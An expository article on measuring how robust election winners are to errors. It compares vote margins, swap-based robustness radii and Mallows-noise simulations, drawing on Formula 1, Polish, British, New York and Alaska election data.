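Real voters hear the same news and respond to the same campaigns, so their choices tend to move together. Suppose that events before a two-candidate election set candidate a's support at a random level, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of two percentage points. With a million voters, the margin is then typically thousands of ballots. The chance that it is below 500 is about 2%, compared with 68% if each voter tossed a coin.

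Very close elections are much rarer than they would be if voters chose by coin toss. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that about one in 15,000 voters in American state elections casts a decisive vote. If voters tossed coins, decisive votes would be that rare only in an electorate of about 140 million.

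Counting errors can also share a cause. In Oakland, one wrong software setting affected 235 ballots. A calculation that treats such errors as independent will make the result look safer than it is.

### Errors smaller than a ballot

The margin takes no account of how much each ballot changes. Boehmer and colleagues illustrate the problem with two elections of 99 voters. With ten candidates, they look like this:

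| | 50 voters | 49 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Election 1 | a first, b second | b first, a last |
| Election 2 | a first, b last | b first, a second |

Candidate a wins both elections under plurality, by 50 votes to 49. In Election 1, b wins if one of a's 50 voters swaps the top two names. In Election 2, b wins if two of a's voters each swap a with their second choice, which leaves a with 48 first places and b with 49. Boehmer and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that b can win Election 2 only if a voter moves b from last place to first.

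Their contrast does hold under maximin. Candidate a beats b by 50 to 49 in both elections, so changing one ballot is enough to unseat a. Unseating a takes one swap of neighbouring names in Election 1 but nine in Election 2, because there b must pass every other candidate on a ballot.

In *On Elections with Robust Winners*, Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind define the robustness radius as the smallest number of such swaps after which the winner is no longer the only winner. They show how to compute it in polynomial time for all positional scoring rules and for the Condorcet winner.

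For a scoring rule, the algorithm considers each rival in turn. For each ballot, it finds the most that each number of swaps can reduce the winner's lead over that rival, by moving the winner down, the rival up, or both. It then goes through the ballots one by one, recording the best way to divide each number of swaps among the ballots considered so far.

Under Borda, swapping the winner with the rival closes the gap by two points, while any other useful swap closes it by one, so the best ballots to start with are those that rank the rival directly below the winner. In the 100-ballot election, b leads a by 21 points and 35 ballots rank a directly below b, so eleven swaps are enough, compared with six changed ballots. Under plurality and IRV, 5 and 2 swaps are needed, the same as the margins, because the most damaging change to a ballot is a single swap.

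Shiryaev and colleagues also study how large the radius can be. In elections with the largest possible radius, every voter ranks the winner first. With n voters and a large number m of candidates, that radius is about nm/2 for Borda, between 0.167nm and 0.183nm for the Condorcet winner, and just under n for plurality.

By this measure, Borda is very robust and plurality is fragile. This contrasts with earlier work by Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, who looked at the least robust elections and the share of swaps that leave the winner unchanged. Plurality did well and Borda did badly in that work, because most swaps don't involve first place and so can't affect a plurality count, while every swap changes two Borda scores.

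### Random swaps

The robustness radius still describes the worst case. Under plurality, it is 1 in both Election 1 and Election 2 above, but single swaps affect the two elections differently. In Election 1, 50 of the 891 possible single swaps, or 5.6%, elect b. In Election 2, no single swap elects b, though 50 produce a tie and another 49 increase a's lead.

Boehmer and colleagues therefore estimate how likely the winner is to survive random swaps. They replace each ballot with one drawn from the Mallows model, in which a ranking k swaps away from the original ballot has probability proportional to φ^k, with φ between 0 and 1. With three candidates and φ = 0.1, a ballot stays the same 82% of the time, changes by one swap 16% of the time, and almost never reverses completely.

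The effect of φ depends on the number of candidates, as *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) reports. At φ = ½, the average number of swaps with three candidates is 60% of the average for completely random rankings, but with ten candidates it is only 32%. Boehmer and colleagues use this ratio as their noise level, so 0 leaves every ballot unchanged and 1 makes all rankings equally likely.

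Calculating the exact probabilities is intractable, so they simulate 500 elections at each noise level. They report the 50%-winner threshold, the lowest noise level at which the original winner wins less than half the time.

They first tested five rules on artificial elections with 100 voters and ten candidates. When the voters' rankings were similar, Copeland and Borda had the most robust winners, followed by Bucklin, IRV and plurality. For completely random ballots, the average threshold was about 0.2 under plurality and IRV and 0.4 under the other three. A plurality count can fail to show a strong rival who is second on many ballots, as b is in Election 1.

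### How often random swaps unseat real winners

Boehmer and colleagues took their real data from Formula 1 seasons and from parliaments and councils elected by district, because voters in large elections rarely give complete rankings. Each race or district serves as one ballot that ranks the drivers or parties by their results there.

| Data | Elections | 50%-winner threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 championships, 1981–2018 | 38 | 0.36 on average; below 0.1 in eight |
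| Polish city councils, 2014 | 1,193 without ties | 0.78 on average; below 0.2 in seven |
| British general elections, 1974–2019 | 12 | At least 0.9 in ten; 0.5 and 0.07 in the two elections of 1974 |

The 2007 Formula 1 champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. He would have lost the title under 20 of the 357 possible single swaps. With an average of five random swaps across the season, he lost 22% of the time.

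Random swaps can also favour one contender. The 1994 champion won by one point, with eight wins and two second places, and either missed or failed to finish the other six races. Swapping him with a neighbour in the results reduced his points in ten cases out of 12, and any one of those ten swaps would have lost him the title. His closest rival became the more likely champion at a noise level of only 0.0275. The 2008 champion also won by one point but remained the most likely winner at every noise level up to 0.5.

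The score gap is therefore only a rough guide. Its correlation with the threshold was 0.66 for Formula 1 and 0.48 for the Polish councils. A winner with a high threshold can also lose at low noise levels. The 2014 Formula 1 champion led by 42 points and had a threshold of 0.43, yet he lost 10% of the time at a noise level of 0.04.

In the British election of February 1974, Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. With an average of about 13 swaps, Labour lost its lead in seats 11.7% of the time. But each swap reverses the order of two parties in a whole constituency, which could take a handful of votes or thousands, so 11.7% isn't the chance that errors on individual ballots would change the government.

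Later work applies the same ideas to other kinds of decision. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) studies committees elected by voters who approve any number of candidates. It examines how many approvals must be added, removed or swapped to change the committee, and how likely random changes are to do so. *Worst- and Average-Case Robustness of Stable Matchings* (2024) does the same for matchings, which are stable when no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. It also proves that computing the probability that a matching stays stable under Mallows noise is at least as hard as counting the nearby sets of preferences that keep it stable.

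### Margins in New York and Alaska

Real ranked elections are rarely as close as the tied case of the dichotomy theorem. *Simpler Than You Think*, from February 2026, gives margins for 54 races in New York City's 2021 Democratic primaries and 52 races in its 2024 Alaska data. It defines the margin as the smallest number of added ballots that would change the winner, as a percentage of the votes cast. In the American IRV races that Blom and colleagues measured, the margin in added ballots was about twice the margin in changed ballots.

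| Margin in added ballots | New York City | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 7 | 11 |
| 5–20% | 24 | 19 |
| 20–30% | 11 | 6 |
| 30–45% | 8 | 3 |
| Over 45% | 4 | 13 |

The median margin is about 16% in New York and 14% in Alaska, or very roughly 8% and 7% in changed ballots. The closest race was for Alaska's House District 28, where the margin was 0.1% of 7,827 votes, or about eight added ballots. Coin tosses could easily produce a result that close, but they would hardly ever produce Eric Adams's lead of 7,197 votes in New York, even though it was only 0.8% of the total. Reversing that lead takes about 3,600 changed ballots. If all 944,261 voters had tossed a coin between him and Kathryn Garcia, reversing the result would have taken more than 1,250 changed ballots only 1% of the time.

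*Simpler Than You Think* also compares these margins with those of earlier plurality elections. The average margin fell by 9.2 percentage points in New York between 2017 and 2021, and by 11.4 points in Alaska between 2020 and 2024. The earlier margins are the differences in votes between the top two candidates. Under plurality, this difference is also the number of ballots one would have to add to change the winner, so the units match.

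The Alaska figure depends heavily on which races it includes. The paper reports a 42% fall, which implies a drop from about 27% to 16%. But the 52 margins it lists average 30%. They average 15% without the ten nearly uncontested races, where the winner's margin was above 85%, so the reported fall appears to exclude those races. The paper also says that the comparison is not causal. Alaska, for example, had also introduced a primary that sends four candidates to the general election.

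The same study shows how much a probability can depend on its assumptions. Many ballots drop out of an IRV count because all the candidates ranked on them have been eliminated. In 27 of the 54 New York races, the runner-up could have won if voters had completed these ballots in the way most favorable to that candidate. When the researchers filled in the missing choices at random, a different winner was likely in only two races.

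One of those two was the race for mayor, in which about 140,000 ballots had dropped out before the final round. Garcia had almost no chance of winning if those ballots were filled in using the preferences of all voters, but she was the likely winner if they were filled in using the preferences of voters with the same first choice.

### Choosing what to report

A worst-case margin is the right figure when nobody knows how the errors arose, or when they may share a cause or be deliberate. Election officials dealing with a missing batch or a faulty scanner are usually in this position. The report should say whether the margin is measured in changed, added or removed ballots, and whether a tie counts as a change of winner.

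A swap-based measure is better when each error is likely to be small, as when a voter hesitates between two similar candidates or a judge puts neighbouring entries in the wrong order. Shiryaev and colleagues recommend it for voters' mistakes, and whole-ballot margins for malfunctioning machines. A machine that misreads columns can turn a ballot into almost any ranking, so a large swap radius offers little protection against such errors.

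The probability that random errors change the winner is useful when the source of the errors is known, as with random sampling, privacy noise or a scanner with a measured error rate. Reports of this probability should include the error model and the winner's chance of losing at the expected error rate, because a 50% threshold can hide a substantial risk at low noise. If the errors might share a cause, reports should also include the worst-case margin.
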